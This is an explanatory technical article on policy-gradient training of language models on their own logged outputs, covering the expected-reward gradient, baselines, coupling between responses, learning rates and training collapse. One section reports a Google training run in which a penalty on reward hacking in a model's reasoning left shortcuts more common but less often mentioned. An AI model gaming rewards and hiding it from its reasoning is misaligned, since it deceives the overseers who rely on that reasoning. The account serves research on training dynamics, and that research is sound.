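# Policy-gradient training of language models on their own logged outputs: stability and feedback loops

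## Training a language model on a log of its own responses

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model to predict text that people wrote. Many developers then train the model further on its own responses. They collect its responses to a large set of prompts, score each one, and change the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Policy-gradient training is a widely used family of methods for doing this. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it did rather than from examples of what it should have done.

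When a language model trains on its own responses, each update to the model also changes the data used for the next update. This doesn't happen when a model trains on a fixed collection of human text. Some runs keep improving for thousands of updates, while others collapse within a few hundred.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y of t tokens is therefore a product:

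π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A response of a thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁶, so programs store and add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Two versions of the same model are different policies, even if their weights barely differ. Because the probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one at each position, an update that raises one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

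### What a log record holds

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) studies how to learn from the logs of search engines and advertising systems. Each record has four fields: the input, the output the system chose, the feedback on that output, and the probability with which the system chose it. For a language model, these are the prompt, the response, the reward, and the probability of the response under the version of the model that wrote it. That version is called the logging policy and is usually written μ, while π is the version being trained. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, a second model trained on human preferences, a user's reaction, or the model itself.

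Working systems keep more detailed logs. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the probability of each token when it is generated, because recomputing it later may give a different number. *DORA* (2026), a training system for language models, also labels responses with the model version that wrote them. One set of logs in *DORA* has 22,820 records with sixteen responses each, for a total of 365,120 responses, each scored +1 or −1.

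In the *DORA* logs, responses labeled "old" differed in quality from fresh ones because they tended to come from harder problems, not because older model versions wrote worse answers. Hard problems lead to long responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. The median "old" response was 1,495 tokens long, compared with 1,015 for a fresh one. The difference in quality disappeared among problems of equal difficulty.

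Swaminathan and Joachims describe logs as biased, because they over-represent outputs that the logging policy favoured, and incomplete, because they contain no feedback on outputs it never chose. If a model answers a question with a cautious list 95 times in 100, its log will provide plenty of evidence about cautious lists but very little about other answers, including any that users would have liked far better.

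### One training cycle

Engineers load the current weights into a serving program, which answers prompts and logs each prompt and response along with the token probabilities. A scorer adds the reward to the log. A separate training program then reads a batch of records and calculates, for each response, how to change the weights to make it more likely. It combines these changes into one update, towards responses with above-average rewards and away from the rest (the expected-reward gradient gives the exact formula). The new weights go back to the serving program, and the cycle repeats. Most such training uses prepared prompts and simulated tasks, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the code-editor company Cursor runs the cycle on its users' real sessions.

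The simplest systems alternate between serving and training. This wastes hardware because one long response can hold up everything else, so many systems run both at once. Hu and colleagues let each serving machine submit a response as soon as it finishes, and the training program takes the next batch of completed responses, regardless of which versions of the model wrote them. A response's staleness is the number of model updates since it was written. The weights can change while a response is being written, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that the response continues to become staler after completion, while it waits in the queue for training.

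The model's weights change only when somebody runs an update on the log, not during a conversation. A chatbot can use what a user told it ten minutes ago because the serving program includes the earlier conversation in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Products with a "memory" feature can work the same way, by saving notes and pasting them into later prompts. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake may well improve its next reply, but the correction alone doesn't change the model for anyone else.

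Training on logged responses also differs from imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies finished texts, typically by human writers, and each update raises the probability that the model gives to them. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the model never generates anything during imitation. The supplied texts can be far from anything it would have produced, and no example lowers the probability of a bad answer. In contrast, some version of the model generated every response in its own log, and training makes a response less likely if its reward is below average. The log also changes as the model changes, while the supplied texts stay the same.

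### Who wrote the responses, and when

Training is on-policy when the current version of the model wrote the responses, and off-policy when another version or another model wrote them. Offline training uses a fixed log that was collected once. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual off-policy setup, in which each new version of the policy adds its own experience to a buffer and the next update draws on everything collected so far. An offline log gains no new responses, so if an update makes the model overrate some kind of answer, the model never gets to produce that answer and receive a low score for it. The paper notes that many methods that work with off-policy data fail on a purely offline log because they get no fresh data.

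Training described as on-policy is often not exactly so. The essay *Off-Policy RL* (2025) lists the ordinary reasons: the serving program runs a few updates behind, engineers want several updates from each expensive batch, or the serving program uses lower numerical precision to save money. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting a large batch into smaller ones and updating the model after each. The first small batch is on-policy, but by the last, the model has been updated several times since it wrote the responses. It is therefore more useful to ask how far off-policy a run is than whether it is off-policy. Lambert also records a looser use of the term among people who tune models on preference data, who often call text "on-policy" if it came from the version of the model they started from. In the strict sense, that text is off-policy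 from the second update onwards.

Even when their weights are identical, the serving and training programs can also give the same text slightly different probabilities. They add up long sums of rounded numbers in different orders, and the result of such a sum depends on the order, as vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains. Most of the differences are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence through both programs and finds that the serving program wrote "that" where the training program ranked a colon and a line break highest.

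Three more terms are needed to describe how far a policy has moved.

- **Reference model.** A reference model is a fixed copy of the model from an earlier point, often the start of the current stage of training. Developers measure the current policy against it, and many subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance.
- **KL divergence.** The usual measure of that distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and about 0.37 (in natural logarithms) when a policy that had split its probability evenly between two answers now favours one of them 90 to 10.
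- **Entropy.** Entropy, −Σ P(y) log P(y), measures how widely one policy spreads its probability over the possible outputs. The even split has an entropy of 0.69, the 90-to-10 split 0.33, and a policy that always gives the same answer zero.

### How outputs reach later updates

The most direct route for feedback is sampling. Only responses that the model produces receive a reward, and an update that makes one style of answer more likely also makes that style more common in the next log. If the model gives a correct solution a probability of one in a million, that solution will almost certainly not appear in sixteen attempts, and no reward can reinforce it unless it does.

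**Scoring** lets the model influence its own training when the model grades its own answers or when developers train the grader on the model's earlier outputs. A program that checks a sum against the known result prevents this, because it scores a given answer the same way however the model changes.

The reward can also come from **user reactions**, meaning what people do after reading a response. What they read may lead them to phrase the next request differently, trust the system more, or stop asking it certain things. Both the rewards and the prompts in the next log then depend partly on the last version of the model.

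**Reuse of text** is the least direct route. The developer selects some of the model's outputs and trains on them as if they were human examples. Lambert describes two such steps in the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 filtered samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. After a further long round of reinforcement learning, it sampled from the new model, used a filter to help select about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on those as well. Reused outputs can affect a model that did not generate them, even long after the original model has been retired.

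### Instability, drift and feedback loops

Instability, drift and feedback loops are easy to confuse because a training run can show all three at once. Zheng and colleagues call training stable when performance improves steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly, and they monitor entropy and a KL divergence for warning signs. Instability is the absence of this stability, and its severe form is collapse. Drift is a slower, unintended change in behaviour that builds up over many updates, possibly while all the monitored metrics look healthy. A feedback loop is any path by which a model's outputs alter later training. Such a loop need not be harmful, and on-policy training is itself one.

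The training loop ran without trouble in the longest run by Hu and colleagues. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 6,000 updates on its own answers to 1,460 mathematics problems, using responses about four updates old. Its average accuracy on two years of the AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 21.7% to 33.7%, and its entropy settled. Its responses also became shorter, which could be considered a small drift, though its answers improved.

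A model can drift even without a feedback loop. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets from compass directions such as "north" and were then tested on the same task with "left" and "right". Imitating a fixed set of examples kept improving the score on the compass version, but cut the accuracy of individual steps on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 1.3%, although the examples contained nothing that the model had written during training. Work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), also in Lambert's account, suggests that this sort of loss can be predicted, because across many runs the amount a model forgot closely followed its KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96).

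Instability without the other two is harder to find in published work, because nearly every run that collapsed was also training on its own samples. The best evidence comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, which reports two on-policy runs of the same 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether the serving and training programs agreed exactly on token probabilities. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 in the run with the ordinary small disagreements, but climbed to 0.753 in the run with exact agreement. Both runs had the same feedback loop, so the loop alone cannot explain the fall. In theory, training can also be unstable with no loop at all. If a model trains on a fixed log, without generating new samples, and each step is so large that it overshoots the best setting by more than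 the distance it started from, every further step lands farther away, on alternating sides.

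## The expected-reward gradient and what one update changes

A reward is one number for a whole response, with no indication of how that number would have changed if one of the model's weights had been slightly different. Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with the average reward. For one prompt x, the expected reward is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which J rises as that weight increases. A small step along the gradient raises J faster than an equally long step in any other direction.

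### Deriving the gradient

The weights affect J only through the probabilities, because the reward for a given response stays the same. Differentiating therefore gives

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of just ten tokens. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because the terms have no probabilities in front of them, so the sum is not an average over the model's responses. A standard rule of calculus fixes this. The derivative of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π can be replaced with π ∇log π:

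∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R ∇log π].

This gradient is an average over responses drawn from the model, so a program can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by its ∇log π(y | x), and taking the mean. The vector ∇log π(y | x), called U below, is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities, U is also a sum over tokens, and a program computes it the same way it does for imitation.

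In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) gave the name REINFORCE to a family of methods for training networks with random outputs. The acronym describes each update as the product of a nonnegative factor (the learning rate), the reward minus a baseline, and the derivative of the log-probability. He proved that if all weights have the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. If the rates differ, the average update can point in a different direction from the gradient, but never one in which expected reward falls.

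Williams also covered the case that matters for language models, where a single reward arrives at the end of a sequence of steps. Every step then gets the same multiplier. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a solution but corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the response. Only averaging over many responses separates the helpful tokens from the others. When some rewards arrive along the way, the update can be more selective. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that each step can ignore earlier rewards, because a choice cannot affect a reward already received.

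The same textbook calls the estimate unbiased, meaning it would equal the true gradient if averaged over many batches collected with the current policy. The estimate from any one batch can be far from the true gradient. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that U for a long response sums thousands of token terms, most of which have nothing to do with the reward.

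The derivation also holds the prompts and the scoring rule fixed. Williams explicitly assumes that both come from distributions that do not change over time, since otherwise the same weights could have a different expected reward later. A chatbot whose users adapt to it breaks this assumption. The gradient then gives the direction that would have increased reward on the logged prompts, but omits how the update affects later prompts and users' reactions. If the model grades its own answers, R also depends on the weights, and differentiating J produces an extra term, E[∇R], missing from the formula above.

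### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Most systems multiply U by the reward minus a baseline b, instead of by the reward itself. This looks as if it should change the direction of the update, but the subtracted part averages to zero:

E[b ∇log π] = b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the responses come from the current policy and the baseline does not depend on the response it is compared with. The baseline may vary from prompt to prompt. When the responses come from an old log, the choice of baseline changes the average update, which is one reason failed responses in old logs can destabilise training.

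A common baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Strictly, the average should leave out the response being updated on, because the baseline should not depend on that response. Including it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses, so with sixteen responses the expected update has the right direction and 15/16 of the right length.

### The update for a handful of responses

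The effect of one update is easiest to see when the model chooses between a few complete responses. Let each response a have its own adjustable number z_a, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_k).

A language model uses the same function to choose each token, with one logit per token in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm gives log π_c = z_c − log Σ exp(z_k). The derivative of this with respect to z_a is 1 − π_a if a is the response c, and −π_a otherwise. If the model samples response c and receives reward r, the logits therefore change by

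Δz_a = η (r − b) (1[a = c] − π_a),

where η is the learning rate and 1[a = c] is one for the sampled response and zero for the rest. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives this rule as an algorithm, and Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that the changes always sum to zero. What one response gains, the others lose in proportion to their current probabilities.

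Averaging the rule over the responses that the model might have sampled gives the expected change:

E[Δz_a] = η π_a (r_a − r̄),

where r̄ is the mean reward under the current policy. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) contains a short proof. The baseline has dropped out, as it should.

Suppose that a model gives response A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and that their rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.6. With that as the baseline, the possible updates (in units of η) are:

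| Sampled response | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.24 | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.6 | +0.36 | +0.18 | −0.54 |
| Average | | | −0.06 | +0.12 | −0.06 |

On average, the probability of B rises and the probabilities of A and C fall. But when the model samples C, the update raises A twice as much as B, even though A's reward is below average. This is because most of the probability taken from C goes to whichever response was already more likely.

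Li sees the single-sample rule as self-regulating. A response that the model already gives 90% of the time moves its own logit by only a tenth of η(r − b), while a rare response moves its logit by nearly the full amount, so the model learns quickly from rare responses and changes little once it is confident. This correctly describes the size of an update after a rare response is sampled, but it can mislead about the speed of learning, because rare responses are seldom sampled. If a response with probability 0.001 earns 1 and everything else earns 0, sampling that response raises its logit by almost η, but the expected change per sample is only about 0.001η. In Li's formula for the overall length of the update, η|r − b| √(1 − 2π_c + Σπ²), the square root is also largest, approaching √2, when one response has nearly all the probability and the model samples a very unlikely one instead.

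The same small models show why a baseline helps. Suppose two equally likely responses have rewards of 11 and 10. With no baseline, sampling the better response raises its logit by 5.5η, and sampling the worse one lowers the better response's logit by 5η. The average change is the correct +0.25η, but the noise is about twenty times as large. With a baseline of 10.5, the better response's logit rises by 0.25η whichever response the model samples.

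The average reward is not always the best baseline. Suppose a correct response has probability 0.9 and reward 1, and an incorrect one has reward 0. The expected change to the correct response's logit is 0.09η. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 makes the change 0.01η nine times in ten and 0.81η the other time. This is noisier than using no baseline, which gives a change of 0.1η nine times in ten and zero otherwise. A baseline of 0.1 gives exactly 0.09η every time. In general, the least noisy baseline is E[r‖U‖²]/E[‖U‖²], the average reward with each response weighted by the squared length of its U. Decugis and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Greensmith and others. It equals the plain average if successes and failures move the weights about equally. Decugis and colleagues warn that this is often not the case for language models, because their failed responses tend to be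 longer.

### Cursor Tab: learning when to stay silent

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab should sometimes show nothing. One way to do this is with a separate filter, such as the one GitHub's Copilot had in 2022. It scored each suggestion using eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself with a policy gradient.

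In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only when p is above 25%. The developers set this threshold by choosing the rewards, and no part of the system has to calculate p explicitly.

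Suppose users accept the model's suggestion 40% of the time in some situation (p = 0.4), and the model shows it half the time. Showing earns 0.15 on average and staying silent earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.075. The gradient is 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.075) = 0.0375 for the "show" logit and −0.0375 for the "silent" logit. A step with η = 1 would raise the chance of showing from 50% to about 51.9%. If users accepted only 20% of the time, the gradient for the "show" logit would be −0.0125, and the model would gradually stop showing the suggestion.

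The gradient of 0.0375 is an average over requests. Without a baseline, an accepted suggestion raises the show logit by 0.375η, a rejected one lowers it by 0.125η, and silence leaves it unchanged, so the average change is (0.2 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.125)η = 0.0375η. The typical error of the estimate falls to the size of the gradient itself after roughly 22 requests in the same situation, which is not an obstacle for a product that handles more than 400 million requests a day.

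The need for on-policy data limits Cursor. After each update, the company deploys the new version and collects users' reactions to it before taking the next step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The production reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is the expected result of a reward that penalises suggestions with a low chance of acceptance. However, the figures compare two released models, so they don't separate the effect of the policy gradient from that of any other difference between the models.

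### Constant rewards and accepted-only training

If every response earns the same reward k, the expected gradient is k E[∇log π], which is zero by the same argument as for the baseline. A model that trains on all of its own samples therefore has no average direction of change. Each individual step still moves the model towards whatever it sampled. In the three-response example, a reward of 1 for everything and no baseline would raise C's logit by 0.9η whenever C was sampled and lower it by 0.1η the other 90% of the time. These steps cancel on average but not in any particular run, so the model drifts at random. This drift matters when developers reuse model outputs as training text.

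When a developer fine-tunes a model only on its responses that pass a check, the update adds up ∇log π over the accepted responses and gives the rejected ones no weight. This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for accepted responses, 0 for rejected ones and no baseline, so the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning on the acceptance rate, even though it looks like imitation. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) places several well-known methods in this group, including STaR and ReST, which train models on their own successful answers.

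The match is exact only if the samples come from the current policy, but developers often take many steps on one batch of accepted responses. It also requires averaging over all responses, because averaging over only the accepted ones divides the gradient by the acceptance rate. If a developer does this separately for every prompt, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets ten times the weight it would otherwise have, and the update follows the gradient of the logarithm of the acceptance rate.

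Decugis and colleagues found that in practice, discarding failures does more than add noise, even though pushing successes up has the same effect on average as pushing failures down. They traced part of the difference to tokens that the model never samples. Each success slightly lowers the logits of these tokens, because they are among the "others" in the softmax rule, and each failure raises them. These effects cancel if the advantages in a batch sum to zero. Accepted-only training has no failures to balance the successes, so every unsampled token gets a downward push in proportion to its probability.

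With plain gradient steps that push would be negligible, because the probabilities are tiny. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. According to Decugis and colleagues, Adam moves all the unsampled tokens by about the same amount, however small their gradients were, and only the sign of the summed advantages determines whether they go up or down. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, giving successes more weight than failures made entropy collapse, while too much weight on failures flattened the distribution and could block learning. So the two methods can produce different models even though they have the same expected gradient.

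### How an update on one response changes others

In the examples so far, each response had its own logit. In a language model, the same weights produce every response to every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely will also change the probabilities of many others, including responses that were never sampled.

For small steps, the size of this effect has a simple formula. An update on response j with advantage A_j changes the weights by η A_j U_j. The log-probability of another response i then changes by approximately the dot product of U_i with that step:

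Δ log π(i) ≈ η A_j (U_i · U_j).

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) calls the dot product U_i · U_j the coupling between the two responses. Rewarding one response makes the other more likely if the coupling is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the coupling is close to zero, the responses hardly affect each other. The same calculation works for responses to two different prompts.

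Coupling exists even in the three-response example. For separate logits, the coupling between two different responses is Σπ² − π_i − π_j. For B and C this is 0.46 − 0.4 = 0.06, so rewarding B makes C slightly more likely. C's logit falls, but A's falls much further. With η = 0.1, sampling B raises the probability of C from 10% to 10.02%. With η = 1, the same update lowers it to 9.96%, because the formula is a first-order approximation and is inaccurate for large steps.

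Shared features make the effect much stronger. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) analyses policies that compute each logit from a list of features φ of the response. The expected change to the logit of response a is then

η Σ (φ_a · φ_i) π_i (r_i − r̄),

a sum over all responses i, each weighted by how much its features overlap with those of a. Suppose that A has a feature of its own, while C has half as much of B's feature as B does. C's logit now changes by 0.5 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.06 = +0.045 (in units of η). The worst of the three responses becomes more likely because it resembles the best one. Sampling noise has nothing to do with it, since this is the exact expected gradient. More samples wouldn't help, although later updates may correct the error if C keeps turning up and earning nothing.

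Huang and colleagues measured coupling between correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They had another language model sort the solutions by method. Coupling was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. Rewarding one algebraic proof thus tends to make other algebraic proofs of the same result more likely, and may make a geometric one less likely. The measurement covers only one model and only correct answers, but it suggests that gradient updates act on something closer to a method than to a particular string of words.

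### Does the update reinforce an intention?

If updates can reinforce a method, they may also reinforce the motivation behind a response. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises a framework in which highly rewarded behaviours "reinforce their underlying motivation" at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. On this view, punishing a model for cheating should make it less inclined to cheat.

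The formula contains rewards, probabilities and their derivatives, but no term for motivation, so two responses with the same text get the same update whatever led to them. Jackson and colleagues take a similar approach to Tab. They presume that the model internally estimates whether the user will accept a suggestion, but leave that estimate to the optimiser. Coupling could make talk of intentions approximately right. If the same internal computation produces many different cheating responses, their U vectors should overlap, and a penalty on one would lower the probability of the others as well. Whether they overlap enough is an empirical question.

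Google tested it by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the company's safety work on its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026 alongside the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google's account includes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning, the text it writes for itself before its answer. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

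Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. Among cases where the model took a shortcut, the share in which the shortcut went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

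The softmax rule predicts this pattern if open and silent shortcuts are separate responses with separate rewards. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 50% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5, takes a shortcut and mentions it 44% of the time, and takes one silently 6% of the time. A shortcut gets a reward of 1, minus 0.8 if the model mentions it. The mean reward is then about 0.4, and the expected logit changes, in units of η, are +0.05 for honesty, −0.09 for the open shortcut and +0.04 for the silent one. The silent shortcut has the highest reward, so it will eventually dominate if training continues long enough. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on the order of the rewards.

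The result counts against the simple version of the intention view. If the penalty had weakened a general inclination to take shortcuts, both shortcuts and talk about them should have become rarer. Any coupling between the shortcuts the model mentions and those it doesn't was evidently too weak to make shortcuts rarer overall.

A defender of the view could reasonably reply that the ordinary reward presumably kept rewarding shortcuts throughout the run, so it may have strengthened the motivation to take them while the penalty taught the model only to leave them out of its reasoning. Puria draws this distinction between training that targets a model's actions and training that targets its motivations, and urges humility about predicting the effects of the latter. The reply is consistent with Google's comparison run, where the grader could no longer see the reasoning and mentions of shortcuts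 stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the penalized run. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since the ordinary reward alone could have produced it.

Arguments like this one have mostly been qualitative. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. For Google's run, it would measure separately how much the ordinary reward and the penalty contributed.

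## The learning rate and how far the model moves

The gradient gives a direction in weight space, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move along it. Even when the direction is correct, a long step can produce a bad update, because the gradient describes the model only at its current weights. Once the model's probabilities have changed, moving in the same direction may no longer raise the reward. The change in probabilities is what matters, and the size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to it, because some weights barely affect the output while others affect almost every token.

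### How far one step moves the policy

KL divergence measures the change in the probabilities. Suppose an update changes the weights by a small vector Δ. The log-probability of a response then changes by about U · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log π(y | x). The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is minus the average of this change over the old policy's responses. U averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the expected gradient, so only the second term remains. Differentiating Σπ = 1 twice shows that E[H] = −E[UUᵀ], and therefore

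KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[UUᵀ].

F is called the Fisher matrix. It describes how strongly a small change in the weights, in any given direction, alters the model's output probabilities. The product ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared change in the log-probability of a response, so it is large for directions that affect many responses and zero for directions that affect none. With Δ = ηg, where g is the estimated gradient, this becomes

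KL ≈ ½ η² gᵀFg.

Doubling the learning rate roughly quadruples the KL divergence. According to *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the error in this quadratic approximation scales with the cube of the step size, so it is accurate only for small steps.

If each response has its own logit, F is diag(π) − ππᵀ, and ΔᵀFΔ is the variance of the logit changes under the policy. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for F. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average update changes the logits by −0.06η, +0.12η and −0.06η. With η = 1, the expected reward rises by 0.022 and the KL divergence is 0.0035. With η = 2, the expected reward rises by 0.046 and the KL divergence is 0.0142. Doubling η about doubles the reward gain, but the policy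 moves about four times as far, as measured by KL divergence.

Updates from single samples move the policy further than the average update does. In the same example, they produce an average KL divergence of about 0.012η², 3.5 times that of the average update. The difference is noise, and most of it cancels over many samples.

For a language model, programs usually measure the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities and average it over positions. A small average can still mean a large change in whole responses, because the per-token divergences add up. An average of 0.0002 per token comes to 0.2 over a 1,000-token response.

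### Steady steps and random steps

Over many updates, the total movement depends on whether the steps point in the same direction. If k steps all do, the weights move k times as far as in one step, and the KL divergence is k² times as large. If the steps are independent noise, they partly cancel, and the KL divergence grows only in proportion to k. After a hundred steps with a KL divergence of 0.0001 each, the total KL divergence is about 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

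This is why a smaller learning rate reduces noise. If a developer halves η and takes twice as many steps, the steady part of the gradient carries the weights just as far, but the KL divergence due to noise falls by half. The price is twice as many batches of responses. (The same concern leads some developers to scale the rate by effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the batch.)

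Averaging the gradient over recent updates is another way to reduce noise. In experiments on Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-4B-Base model, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) found that heavier averaging combined with a smaller learning rate made training more stable, with equal or slightly better performance.

### What Adam changes

The formula with gᵀFg applies to plain gradient steps. Adam instead keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a weight with a constant gradient moves by about η per update. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make plain steps 100 times as long but leave Adam's almost unchanged.

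Plain steps also shrink as a model masters its training problems, even if η stays fixed, because the advantages and the U vectors both get smaller. Adam's steps don't shrink in the same way. With the usual setting, where the running average keeps 90% of its previous value at each update, a weight whose gradient is pure noise still moves by about 0.23η per update. So a model with little left to learn can keep moving at nearly the same pace, mostly at random, unless η is lowered.

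Developers can also limit the KL divergence directly. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the KL divergence of each proposed update, then rescales the update to fit a budget. If the predicted value is four times the budget, it halves the step. A 27-billion-parameter model's score on held-out reasoning problems rose from 39.7% to 62.9% over more than 1,100 steps of this training, with the budget falling over time. The method can therefore work at this scale, but there was no matching run without the budget, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from the budget.

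### Collapse at a constant learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, studied what happens when the learning rate is too high for a long run. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 64 prompts with 16 responses each, all generated with the current weights. They applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model and kept the learning rate constant at the default, 10⁻⁶.

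The 4-billion-parameter model improved until about step 300, when its accuracy on the validation problems collapsed. At about the same time, the gap widened between the probabilities that the serving and training programs computed for the same text. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was also rising. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign of noise, since the true gradient should shrink as a model learns its training problems. That is plausible, but the norm combines signal and noise, which they did not measure separately.

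Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the disagreement small. The faster run improved steadily and then collapsed, while the slower one surged at around step 1,500, so the slower run did not simply repeat the faster one at a tenth of the speed.

Such a low rate wastes time early on, when larger steps are safe, so the researchers looked for a signal for when to lower the rate. They chose response length, because the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps at around step 100, long before accuracy fell. Longer responses also leave more room for numerical error to build up.

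The researchers' schedule holds the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for a set number of steps, then halves it each time that many steps pass, until it reaches 10% of the original. For the smaller model, whose responses surged in length at step 110, periods of 125 and 204 steps both kept training stable, but a period of 250 only postponed the collapse. For the larger model, whose surge came at step 90, a period of 160 steps worked best, and one of 204 led to a decline on competition problems. The researchers recommend first reducing the rate at about 1.8 times the step number of the surge. They derived that factor from the same two models on which they report its success, so other models may need a different one.

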